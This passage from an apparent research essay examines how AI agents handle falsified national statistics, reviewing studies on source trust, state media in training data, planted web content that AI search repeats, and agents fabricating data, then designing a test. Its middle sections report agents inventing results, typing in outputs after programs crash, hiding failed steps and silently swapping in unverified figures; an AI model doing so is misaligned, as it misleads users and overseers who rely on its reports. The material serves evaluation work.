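These differences suggest that agents would catch fewer falsified statistics than planted errors, at least if the published accounts are consistent with each other. But some of the failures in the experiments would matter less with official statistics. Repeating a planted value is always a mistake, while an agent that repeats an official figure has at least correctly reported what the government published. A test of agents on national statistics would therefore have to score whether the agent reports the figure correctly separately from whether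 it warns that the figure may be false.

Adding a second agent as a checker doesn't solve the problem if both agents see the same source. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines an AI research assistant for a historical archive in New York. Its search tool printed "Found 20 document(s)" for 1920, although 4,772 documents matched and the tool had stopped at 20. An agent relying on this output could tell the user that the archive held only 20 documents from that year, and a checker that saw the same output would have no reason to object.

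Jeffries gave checkers 46 false answers that agents had written after seeing incomplete output of this kind. Two models judged each answer, for a total of 92 verdicts:

| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

A checker that tests only whether an answer is supported will pass Marenia's 7.7 percent, because the figure matches the source. Testing whether the answer is correct doesn't help if the checker has only the same growth rate to work from. It also needs the components or, if the office has made them add up to 112, evidence from outside the office.

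## How the source of a figure affects whether agents believe it

An agent that has found outside evidence still has to decide how much to believe the official figure. If Marenia's statistical office reports growth of 7.7 percent and a private research firm estimates 3 percent, the numbers alone don't show which is more accurate. In experiments, language models tend to favor the government source when nothing else distinguishes the sources, but just repeating the competing claim can reverse that preference.

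### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of tables. Each pair described a fictional person, building, organisation or other entity, and the two tables differed in one detail, such as the town where an organisation had its headquarters. Both versions were plausible, and the models couldn't have memorised the answer because the entities didn't exist. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

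The model had to choose between answers A and B. A model may lean towards one of them even without a source, for instance because it comes first, so Schuster and colleagues measured how much the sources changed the answer:

source preference = probability of A with sources − probability of A without sources

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 55 percent when neither table has a source, and 70 percent when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user. Its preference for the government source is then 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

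All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also ranked higher.

In another test the models could answer "Can't be answered", which would have been the sensible choice when two equally plausible tables had no source. The average probability they gave to this answer was:

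| Model | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| The other eight models | 0.2% to 9.1% | 0.2% to 12.1% |

Most of the models almost always picked a side. An agent that did the same with Marenia's accounts would choose 107 or 112, when it should report that it can't tell which is right.

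Asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

The experiment can't show whether models take into account that a government has a reason to lie when it publishes its own growth rate. The government agencies in the experiment, such as a civil registry, had no reason to lie about a fictional person's date of birth.

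### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a claim from social media, which had ranked lowest, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| Social media claim | Average change in preference | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
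| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |

The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to how many users supported it. A second copy of the table reversed the ranking, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared only once, a second user agreeing with the first made little difference.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. When a government and a social media user disagreed, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition in Gemma 3 4B from 33.2 to 7.2 points. The model's original preference for the government was only 3.4 points, so repetition had influenced it far more than the source had.

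Newspapers, databases and encyclopedias usually copy the government's official growth rate, while an independent estimate may appear in a single report. Agents would therefore be more likely to believe a falsified official figure, both because of its source and because it is repeated in many places.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Yang and colleagues included newer models in their tests, but none of the source labels named a government.

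Tests of commercial products suggest that a preference for institutions doesn't always carry over to web search. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, five AI tools, including Gemini and Perplexity, believed a false article on the blogging site Medium over a fictional company's own FAQ. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* disputes the interpretation but agrees that detailed false accounts spread faster than the company's own information. The test also used a company's website, which is a weaker authority than a statistical office.

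Search results also matter, since a model can't favor a source that the search doesn't return. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers at Cornell found that AI research agents cited user-written sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia in about half of all queries.

### State media in search results and training data

Governments also reach language models through the news organisations they own or control. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from a large collection of web pages used to train models. They counted both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content the government controls as state media.

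State media made up well under 1 percent of the English pages. The share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last jump, in late 2024, happened mostly because independent outlets stopped letting web crawlers copy their pages. State media can be a much larger source in languages with little text online. For example, they supplied 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages.

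Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state media, then asked them, in the languages of the countries involved, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. In one version, a question about Crimea came with articles only from Russian outlets when asked in Russian, and only from Ukrainian outlets when asked in Ukrainian. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had received, and the effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners.

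When the models received articles from all the countries with a claim, their answers became more consistent across languages but not more accurate. State media lowered accuracy in eight of 16 combinations of model and retrieval type and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised accuracy in seven of eight combinations, but this comparison is biased in Wikipedia's favor because the researchers also used it to decide which answers were correct. The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all old by late 2026.

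State media can also influence a model before it retrieves anything. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection, 1.64 percent of its Chinese documents, matched material that the Chinese state had coordinated. When the researchers trained an open model further on such material, it became more favourable to China's government.

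*Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, by Clark and Kiderra, also reports that across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, and people who write in those languages may differ in other ways, so the training experiment is stronger evidence that state media can cause the bias.

Li and colleagues asked about borders, and Waight and colleagues measured how favourably models described governments, so neither study tested economic figures. The results still give some reason for concern about those figures, because state media also report economic news. An agent that looks up China's growth rate may find it in an article from Xinhua, the state news agency, which Li and colleagues' dataset classifies as state-controlled. The article will normally give the official rate correctly,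 but it doesn't independently confirm it. Retrieving other countries' state media may reveal competing claims to Crimea, but it wouldn't help much with GDP, because usually only one government compiles a country's figure.

### A website of invented statistics

Distrusting governments doesn't protect an agent from false figures, because many other sources are worse. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt launched stateglobe.com, a website of fake statistics that later turned up in a bank's research note and an academic article. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026), his first account of the site, explains how he made it. A program combined 300 topics with 200 countries and used a small OpenAI model to write a page for each combination, with five key statistics and some analysis. This took less than 30 minutes.

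Yesilyurt's accounts differ on the number of pages and the cost. The March account gives 60,000 pages and under 10 dollars. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on a later article by Yesilyurt, gives about 50,000 pages and 50 dollars, though 15,000 additional articles may explain some of the higher cost. At five statistics per page, even 50,000 pages would contain 250,000 invented figures.

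Yesilyurt reports in Journal du Net that ChatGPT opened his pages about 72,000 times in 30 days to answer users' questions. More than 330 websites linked to the site, including Shopify and DHL. The figures also appeared in investment research from Qatar's largest financial group, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. Google indexed nearly all of the pages within a week, but according to Cornelißen, they almost disappeared from its search results after two updates.

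Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which sells services to businesses that want to appear in AI answers. The company profits if clients believe that these answers are easy to influence. Cornelißen adds that the measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools and that outsiders can't check them. The 72,000 is also the number of times ChatGPT opened a page, not the number of times it repeated a false figure. Yesilyurt had also hidden from most crawlers the notice that the site was an experiment, so an agent that read the page's text would have missed the clearest warning.

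The site covered topics such as search engine marketing and web technology, for which most countries publish no official figures. An invented GDP figure would have had to compete with the statistical office's figure and all the sites that copy it. Other tests also suggest that false claims spread most easily where nothing competes with them. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about several topics on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools soon cited a concept the researchers had made up, but posts on the other topics mostly had no effect. An agent is therefore probably more exposed to invented figures when it searches for something obscure, such as a town's e-commerce sales, than for national growth.

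Once a bank and an academic have repeated an invented figure, an agent may find three sources that all go back to one website. The agent should count only the organisations that measured the quantity themselves, and it shouldn't count a page that doesn't say where its figure comes from.

### How Argentines treated official inflation

People face the same problem when they know that their government may be lying. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016) studied households in Argentina, where from 2007 the official inflation rate averaged about 10 percentage points below private estimates. In surveys, households' expectations soon moved away from the official rate and followed the private estimates.

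This could mean that people ignored the official figure, but ignoring it would waste information. If the government always subtracts about 10 points, a rise in the official rate from 10 to 12 percent still suggests that inflation went up. Cavallo and colleagues describe a person who uses that information with this equation:

new belief = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × old belief + w₁ × unofficial rate + w₂ × (official rate − perceived bias)

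The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on how precise the person thinks each source is. Suppose someone believes that inflation is 24 percent, then hears an unofficial rate of 22 percent and an official rate of 10 percent. They think the government subtracts 10 points, so the perceived bias is −10 and the corrected official rate is 20 percent. If both weights are 0.25, the new belief is 0.5 × 24 + 0.25 × 22 + 0.25 × 20, or 22.5 percent. Someone who took the official 10 percent at face value would end up believing 20 percent.

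The perceived bias also changes. A person who starts out trusting the government and then hears an official rate far below all other evidence will attribute the gap partly to chance and partly to manipulation. The more precise they think the statistics are, the faster they lose trust.

In December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues tested the idea in an online survey of 3,138 people. Some respondents received no information. The others read that inflation was about 10, 20 or 30 percent according to either an official or an unofficial indicator. All of these figures came from real indicators. The official consumer price index, for instance, showed about 10 percent, and the official GDP deflator about 20.

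People reacted to an official rate of 10 percent much as they did to an unofficial rate of 20 percent, and to an official rate of 20 percent much as they did to an unofficial rate of 30 percent. On average, they corrected for almost exactly the gap between official and unofficial rates at the time.

*Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics*, the headline of UCLA Anderson Review's summary, slightly overstates the finding. About 61 percent of the respondents had a college degree, compared with 16 percent of the population, and only 24 percent had voted for the president, who had won 54 percent of the vote. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the population, but weighting can't fully correct for who chooses to answer an online survey. Argentines also had unusually good conditions for learning about inflation. It was high enough to affect every wage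 negotiation, newspapers discussed it constantly, and several private indices gave similar figures.

An agent could use the same correction only if it has a good estimate of the bias. Nobody has one for Marenia, and the average overstatement that Martinez found for autocracies is not a substitute. A fixed correction also fails if the government lies only when it needs to. If Marenia reports growth honestly in good years and adds 3 points in bad ones, subtracting an average of 1.5 points gives the wrong answer every year.

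### Whether to trust official figures by default

Trusting official figures is a reasonable starting point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries overstate growth by 3 points, and the official rates of the other 90 are typically off by half a point. Suppose also that outside estimates, such as those based on night lights, are typically off by 2 points. An agent that always believes the official rate will be off by 0.75 points on average, much less than one that always uses the outside estimate. With these numbers, more than 60 countries would have to overstate their growth before the outside estimates became more accurate on average.

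Too much suspicion also does harm. In a US survey that Cavallo and colleagues cite, 32 percent of respondents didn't trust official inflation statistics, and their inflation expectations were on average 50 percent higher than those of respondents who did. Distrust may not have caused all of this difference, but an agent that casts doubt on every official figure could easily spread such mistakes.

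The average does not show where the errors occur, though. In the example's ten dishonest countries, where a user most needs a warning, the outside estimate is better than the official rate. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that interest groups can capture an institution.

Ranking sources by type can fail badly, as it would have in Argentina. After the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, she led a think tank that published its own price index using the statistical institute's old method. An agent that always ranks government sources above private ones would have preferred the index published by her replacements. It would also have missed differences within the public sector, because some provinces that weren't aligned with the federal government kept publishing honest price indices.

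The agent should therefore keep trusting official figures until there are specific signs that the office has lost its independence. In Argentina these signs appeared early. In February 2007, the month the government fired Bevacqua, official monthly inflation fell from 1.1 to 0.4 percent, and employees of the institute told the public about the interference. The institute stopped publishing several detailed series and announced changes to its methods but never disclosed what they were. These signs did not reveal the true inflation rate, but they justified a warning next to the official one. An agent that waited for the IMF to censure Argentina would not have added that warning until February 2013.

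## When agents invent figures to complete an analysis

An agent checking a doubtful official figure needs other data, which it can't always get. The database may be offline, the table may exist only as an image, or the agent's own program may crash. The agent can then report the gap or invent values and continue. Most documented cases of invented values come from scientific research, not economics, but agents that check national statistics use the same tools in much the same order.

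### From an unreadable table to a confidence interval

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carried out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of earlier studies that had measured weight gain at different doses. When the agent tried to read one of these studies, its web tool returned a message that the averages and standard deviations were in unreadable images and that the tool could not make them up. The agent then wrote a program that assumed a gain of about 2,800 grams in one control group and filled in averages from assumed baselines and scattered remarks in the text.

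After that, the program did ordinary statistics. It calculated a standard measure of effect size, Hedges' g:

g = correction for small samples × (treated average − control average) / standard deviation

The agent reported an effect of 0.29 at a 5 percent dose, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.94, and a statistically significant effect of −2.55 at 15 percent. Fei and colleagues call the case borderline because some of the inputs were real and the agent had labelled the step a reconstruction. But its conclusion about doses depended on the invented inputs.

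The formula treats an assumed average like a measured one, so the interval leaves out the biggest source of uncertainty, which is whether the assumed values were right.

Filling gaps can even make a result look more precise. Suppose an agent wants a country's average growth over ten years but can read only six of the annual rates: 2, 6, 1, 7, 3 and 5 percent. It fills in the other four years with the average, 4 percent:

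| | Six real figures | Six real and four invented |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 4% | 4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5% to 6.5% | 2.7% to 5.3% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The interval is half as wide, although the agent has learned nothing new. Growth also looks smoother, so if the agent later checked how volatile growth was, it might blame the statistical office for a pattern it had created itself.

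### How often agents invent results

Fei and colleagues had eight agents each work through 100 research tasks built from published papers. Another agent, the judge, then examined the logs, code and files of all 800 runs and sorted the problems into 45 types. It found invented results in 125 runs, or 15.6 percent. Fei and colleagues call this type of failure "empirically rare", which is fair only in comparison with the most common ones. The numbers of affected runs out of 100 were:

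| Model | Invented results | Invented citations or steps | Found a serious flaw but didn't fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 14 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 27 | 82 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 22 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 66 | 87 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 42 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 58 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 39 | 87 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 44 | 92 |

GPT-5 mini seldom invented results but often invented citations or steps of the analysis, so a low rate of one kind of fabrication doesn't make an agent trustworthy in general. In one run, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported cross-checking 30 items in one historical text and 14 in another, but its code contained no such check. An automatic grader that never compared the report with the code gave the run full marks.

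Outright invention was much rarer in the strongest systems, but claims that an agent's own files didn't support were about equally common in all eight. For example, GPT-5 mini reported that a reduced neural network used about 596 picojoules of energy, while its results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the number in the text, based on an assumption it never tested.

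These rates are approximate. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for each type of failure. The judge normally had to list at least 28 problems per run and start again if it found too few, which may have inflated the counts. It was a Claude model, like the two agents with the fewest invented results, so it may have rated them more leniently.

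### Failed programs and failed downloads

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, ran too slowly or never reached a stable result. Instead of looking for the cause, the agent filled the output files with fixed values, simplified formulas or hand-fitted curves. The files had the required format, so the problem was hard to see from them alone.

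In one task, the agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation of a quantum system. The scripts that plotted the figures did not use the simulation but calculated exponential curves from constants that the agent had typed into the code. Several of the main figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

The instructions had forbidden agents from typing in results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during long tasks. The requirement to deliver complete output files may also have contributed, since an agent whose program doesn't work can meet it only by making up data. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often agents invented data. The best agent scored 92 percent for delivering the required files but 21 percent for the accuracy of the data in them.

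In *GenoMAS*, Liu, Li and Wang (2025) found a similar gap in genetics. They gave the coding agent Claude Code 1,384 problems that asked which genes go with a trait such as high blood pressure. It ran without errors and saved a result for 12 percent of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4, and for 99 percent with the newer Claude Sonnet 5. But its average accuracy with Sonnet 5 was 47 percent, on a score that combines how many of the reported genes were right with how many of the right genes it reported. The score doesn't measure whether any wrong answers were invented, but the gap shows that a saved file is weak evidence that the analysis worked.

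Liu and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3 model to name the genes without any data. About 16 percent of the genes it named were right, compared with less than 1 percent for a random selection. An answer that uses no data can therefore look informed, which makes it harder to recognise.

The Earth science report *From FAIR to AWARE*, by Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), describes failures in four agent systems built by the researchers' own group. After failed downloads, agents filled variables with random numbers and gave the variables names that suggested climate model output. In another case, every route to a cloud archive failed, the last at a page that required payment, and the agent invented the data it couldn't download. Early versions of the systems also published made-up climate averages and cited real datasets as their source. The report's 28 incidents are illustrations,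 so they can't show how common such behaviour is.

Random numbers can also pass a check that compares the figures in an answer with saved tool outputs and recorded calculations, because a recorded calculation produced them. To catch them, the check would have to trace each calculation back to its inputs and confirm that those came from a source.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't report

An agent can also mislead the user without inventing a number, by not reporting that a step failed. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a system whose literature search crashed after a software change. In the affected sessions, the system reported that there were no relevant documents. In another case, because of gaps in its location data, a database had no disaster records for a coastal city prone to storm surges. A reader could easily take the empty result to mean that the city was safe.

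The same could happen with Marenia. If its electricity database is offline and the agent writes that it found no conflict between GDP growth and electricity use, the sentence is true but misleading, because the agent never made the comparison.

Fei and colleagues found that reports left out a critical limitation in 62 percent of runs. Sometimes the agent mentioned the problem only where few readers would see it. One agent compared a neural network with a simple method for forecasting energy demand and found that the simple method did 22.4 percent better. When it reviewed its own report, it noted that the network was almost certainly broken and called the main finding "uninterpretable". The abstract still presented the 22.4 percent as the result.

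### How an agent could close Marenia's gap

Marenia's components for year 2 add up to 107, and the office published a GDP of 112. Suppose an agent notices the gap, remembers that GDP includes changes in inventories, and searches for that series. The database returns nothing. The agent then writes a line of code:

change in inventories = 112 − 107 = 5

It adds the result to the accounts and calculates how much each component contributed to the rise in nominal GDP, in billions:

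| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Consumption | 3 |
| Investment | 2 |
| Government purchases | 2 |
| Net exports | 0 |
| Change in inventories (invented) | 5 |
| GDP | 12 |

Inventories now appear to explain 42 percent of nominal growth, more than any other component. The agent may then explain why firms stocked up, perhaps because they expected strong demand. It may also allow for an error of 10 percent in the inventory figure, which gives a GDP of 111.5 to 112.5 and real growth of 7.2 to 8.2 percent. This range excludes the 2.9 percent implied by the published components only because the agent assumed from the start that the total was right.

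If the agent adds up the components again, they will match the total, as they would have matched any total. If the office had published 130, the same line of code would have given an inventory change of 23. Fei and colleagues found circular checks or similar shortcuts in 69 percent of runs.

### Imputation and invention

Filling a gap isn't always wrong. Statisticians regularly estimate missing values from the data they have, a practice called imputation. Liu and colleagues include it among the critical steps of a standard gene analysis, and their system uses a public database to predict characteristics missing from a dataset. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis also fills a gap when it estimates some wholesalers' inventories.

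When analysts impute a figure rather than invent it, they base the estimate on relevant data, state the method, mark the value as estimated and carry its uncertainty into the final result. For Marenia, an agent could look at inventory changes in similar countries. If these are usually between −1 and 1 percent of GDP, Marenia's GDP would be about 106 to 108, and real growth 1.9 to 3.8 percent. At least 4 of the 5 billion would normally remain unexplained. Because the estimate doesn't use the published total, it can show that inventories are an unlikely explanation.

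The agent can also report the 5 itself, as long as it gives the number the right name:

| What the answer gives | What it is |
|---|---|
| Unexplained difference: 5 | A correct calculation |
| Missing item if the total is right: 5, possibly inventories | A labelled assumption |
| Change in inventories: 5 | An invented figure |

National accountants do the first of these when they publish a statistical discrepancy.

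Disclosing a substitute figure is honest, but the figure may still be a poor one. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study needed the energy used to press argan oil. After one unsuccessful search, it used figures for rapeseed and coconut oil instead. It disclosed this, but it had never consulted the standard databases for such figures. Another agent compared private buyers with cooperatives in a simulation of 400 farmers. It had set the reliability of payments at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, so the difference it found followed from its own assumptions. It admitted this in its review.

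An agent that discloses small substitutions can still mislead readers about larger ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that had selected ten climate models for a regional study, three of them for their high resolution. In a later session, the agent replaced those three with coarser versions but still presented the results as coming from the selected ten. It mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes, so a reader could think it had disclosed them all.

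### Low digits in wrong answers

Language models also seem to be biased toward certain digits. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) counted the digits in a large collection of training text and found that their frequencies closely followed Benford's law. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two numbers or finding the next number in a sequence. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers.

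A model that always answered correctly would therefore use each digit 10 percent of the time. Mistral 7B, one of the six, often used the digit 1 more than 12 percent of the time and used 8 and 9 too rarely. The bias was stronger in its errors. Shao and colleagues recorded the first digit that differed from the correct answer, so if a model wrote 8,164 instead of 8,264, they recorded the 1. For Mistral 7B, these first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law.

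The researchers traced the preference mainly to a small number of units in the models' later layers. Switching these units off weakened the preference and corrected some wrong answers, which suggests that the preference causes some of the errors.

### Could a digit test catch invented figures?

Shao and colleagues studied arithmetic mistakes, not invented data, so applying their findings to invented data is an inference. If language models, unlike people, tend to produce low first digits when they invent data, their numbers will look more like real ones, and a Benford test will catch fewer of them.

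By a rough calculation using Cano-Rodríguez's measure, a set of 500 figures reaches the test's threshold when 18 percent of them are invented with evenly spread first digits. If an agent's invented figures deviated from Benford's law only half as much, it could replace about 36 percent of the set before reaching that threshold.

The result would also depend on how the agent invents the figures. A large enough set of random numbers drawn evenly between 100 and 999 will fail the test. Random weights close to 2,800 grams will also fail, but so will genuine weights in that range. The exponential curves in PRBench might pass if they covered several orders of magnitude, for the same reason that steady economic growth produces figures that follow Benford's law.

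No digit test can judge a single value such as Marenia's inventory change of 5. An analyst could expose that figure by tracing it to the line of code that subtracted 107 from 112, and tracing works as well for 500 figures as for one. A digit test is therefore most useful when an analyst has a large table from an agent but no record of how the agent produced it. Even then, passing the test would be only weak evidence that the figures are real.

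## Testing an agent and setting up its work

The experiments so far planted errors in tables, search results and tool returns. No published study seems to have given agents falsified national statistics and measured whether they noticed. Two studies come fairly close. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) feeds altered news to trading agents. It may turn a company's 10 percent gain into anything from 15 to 20 percent, but it keeps inflation and GDP growth within plausible bounds. It studies how false news affects trading and doesn't measure whether agents can tell that a government's figure is false. *RAGShield* (2026) looks for altered amounts in government documents by comparing them with a registry of known figures. This can catch a change from 15,000 to 15,500 dollars made after publication, but not a false figure that the government itself published, because the registry would contain it too.

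The best example of a proper test comes from company accounts. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the accounts of 43 large US companies and changed one figure at a time by between 0.5 and 20 percent. The main comparison used 62 sets of accounts with an error and 43 without, and a prompt that listed which sums to check. Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95 percent of the correct accounts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms.

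In most of the false alarms that Panda examined, the arithmetic was correct. Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory came to 18.2 billion dollars, while its total current assets were 35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 called the difference an error, but the simplified table had left out the other current assets. The prompt probably encouraged such mistakes, because its list of sums included no warning that items might be missing. An agent could make the same mistake with Marenia, whose table may also be incomplete.

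A model that flags every case gets 59 percent of Panda's 105 cases right. In the full collection of 1,985 cases, nearly all of which contain an error, it would score 98 percent. So a test needs plenty of honest accounts, and it should report false alarms separately.

### Building the false accounts

A test for official statistics could use fictional countries. A program would generate each country's accounts for several years, along with matching outside data such as shop prices, electricity use and trading partners' records. The designer would then know the true figures, which nobody does for a real country. The program would falsify some of the accounts in one of four ways. If Marenia's true GDP in year 2 were 107 and its prices really rose by 4 percent, the results could look like this:

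| Alteration | Example | Where an agent could find the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Raised total | GDP of 112, while the components add up to 107 | The accounts themselves |
| Lowered deflator | Prices up 1%, which turns real growth of 2.9% into 5.9% | Shop prices |
| Smoothed series | Growth of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4% instead of 2, 7, 1 and 6% | Electricity use, imports |
| Invented entries | Made-up amounts for 150 of 500 budget entries | First digits |

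The size of the alteration should vary, since a government is more likely to add one percentage point to growth than five. Altered figures should also be rounded in the same way as the rest. Some of Panda's altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals, such as 534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After rounding, Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate fell from 100 to 79 percent.

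The unaltered controls should include some genuine data that look odd, because an agent that objects to all such data would be useless in practice. For example, one country could publish a statistical discrepancy, another could revise its total a month before its components, and a third could have a record harvest that raises GDP but not night lights.

The designer would then vary three parts of the task:

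- The tables come either from the country's statistical office or from no named source.
- The user asks only how fast the country grew, or also asks the agent to check the figures.
- The agent either has access to the outside data or doesn't.

Together these give eight combinations. Comparing the two requests shows whether an agent that misses a conflict can't find it or just doesn't look unless asked. The request that doesn't mention checking is closer to normal use.

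The right answer depends on whether the agent has outside data. If the office lowered the deflator consistently and the agent has no price data, it can't detect the change. It should report that the internal checks passed and that it couldn't test the deflator. An agent that raises an alarm anyway is guessing, even though the figure is false. Panda handled a similar problem by excluding 119 cases in which the altered figure didn't appear in the statements given to the models.

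### Why Argentina would test memory

An agent that calls Argentina's official inflation rate for 2010 false may be remembering a public scandal without having checked anything. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the manipulation lasted until December 2015, and the press had publicised it long before then. This makes the case a weaker test, even though it is among the best documented and real cases may seem more convincing than fictional ones.

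A model can recognise a test case even after researchers remove the names and dates. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested what the model gpt-6-luna could recall about the US economy. The model recalled the index of consumer sentiment with a typical error of only 0.09 points when given dates, and it could often recognise the period from economic data without dates. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found that models can work out hidden names and dates from very little context. A model may have memorised a fact even if it fails to recall it when asked, as *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, so a model's failure to recall a case doesn't prove that the case is safe to use.

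Swapping country names would help somewhat. The designer could put an honest country's figures under Argentina's name and see whether the agent still objects. If it does, it is reacting to the name. The designer could also give the agent only a country and a year and ask whether the statistics were false. The agent should then do better with the figures than without them, which is a higher bar than beating chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, even models trained only on text from before the events could sometimes guess from a date whether growth had been strong, with a best score of 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

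Less famous cases would be better. Wang and colleagues checked their night-light measure against Liaoning province and the city of Zhenjiang, where investigations had found that local leaders falsified statistics. In Liaoning, the measured overstatement rose by about 2.5 percentage points on average after 2010. But such findings usually come years after the figures, and most models' training data will include them. Figures published after a model's training ended avoid this problem, but nobody knows yet which of them are false.

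Fictional countries should therefore make up the main test, supplemented by a few real cases. However, an agent given a fictional country may realise it is being tested and check more carefully than it would in ordinary work.

### What to score

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection | Altered accounts where the agent found the real conflict / altered accounts with evidence to find |
| False alarms | Unaltered accounts that the agent flagged / all unaltered accounts |
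| Adoption | Altered accounts where the answer gives the false figure / all altered accounts |
| Disclosure | Answers that tell the user about the conflict / runs in which the agent found it |
| Invented support | Answers with a figure that has no source or calculation / all answers |

A test should credit an agent with detection only if it identifies the right conflict, because otherwise an agent that complains about everything would score well. The designer should count how often the agent adopts the falsified figure, separately for answers with and without a warning.

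Suppose an agent finds the conflict in 70 of 100 altered accounts and tells the user about it in 42 of those. Its detection rate is 70 percent and its disclosure rate is 60 percent. An evaluator who checked only the answers would measure a success rate of 42 percent, without learning that in 28 of the 58 failures the agent had found the conflict but not told the user.

The answer format has to allow a warning. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 had to read third-quarter GDP growth from a final presentation. It couldn't open the file, so it took 4 percent from a draft that was still awaiting verification, and it didn't mention the switch. The omission was serious, but the task had asked for a single number as the final answer, and the agent may have been following that instruction.

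A program can compute some of the scores, such as whether the agent found a gap of 5 in Marenia's accounts, but others require judgment. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, compared financial models that different professionals had built for the same company. When they graded one professional's model against another's, the median score was only 0.33 out of 1. They therefore check accounting identities exactly but compare matters of judgment with the range of values that professionals use. An agent's estimate of a country's true growth from outside data should also be graded against a range.

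Lu and colleagues also cap the score of any financial model with a basic structural fault. One model passed 96 percent of its checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any forecast year, so they limited its score to 40 out of 100. A similar cap should apply to an agent that invents support for its answer. An agent that spots Marenia's gap and then explains it with made-up inventories shouldn't get most of the marks.

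### How many accounts the test needs

Small tests can't reliably distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of accounts needed in each condition is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

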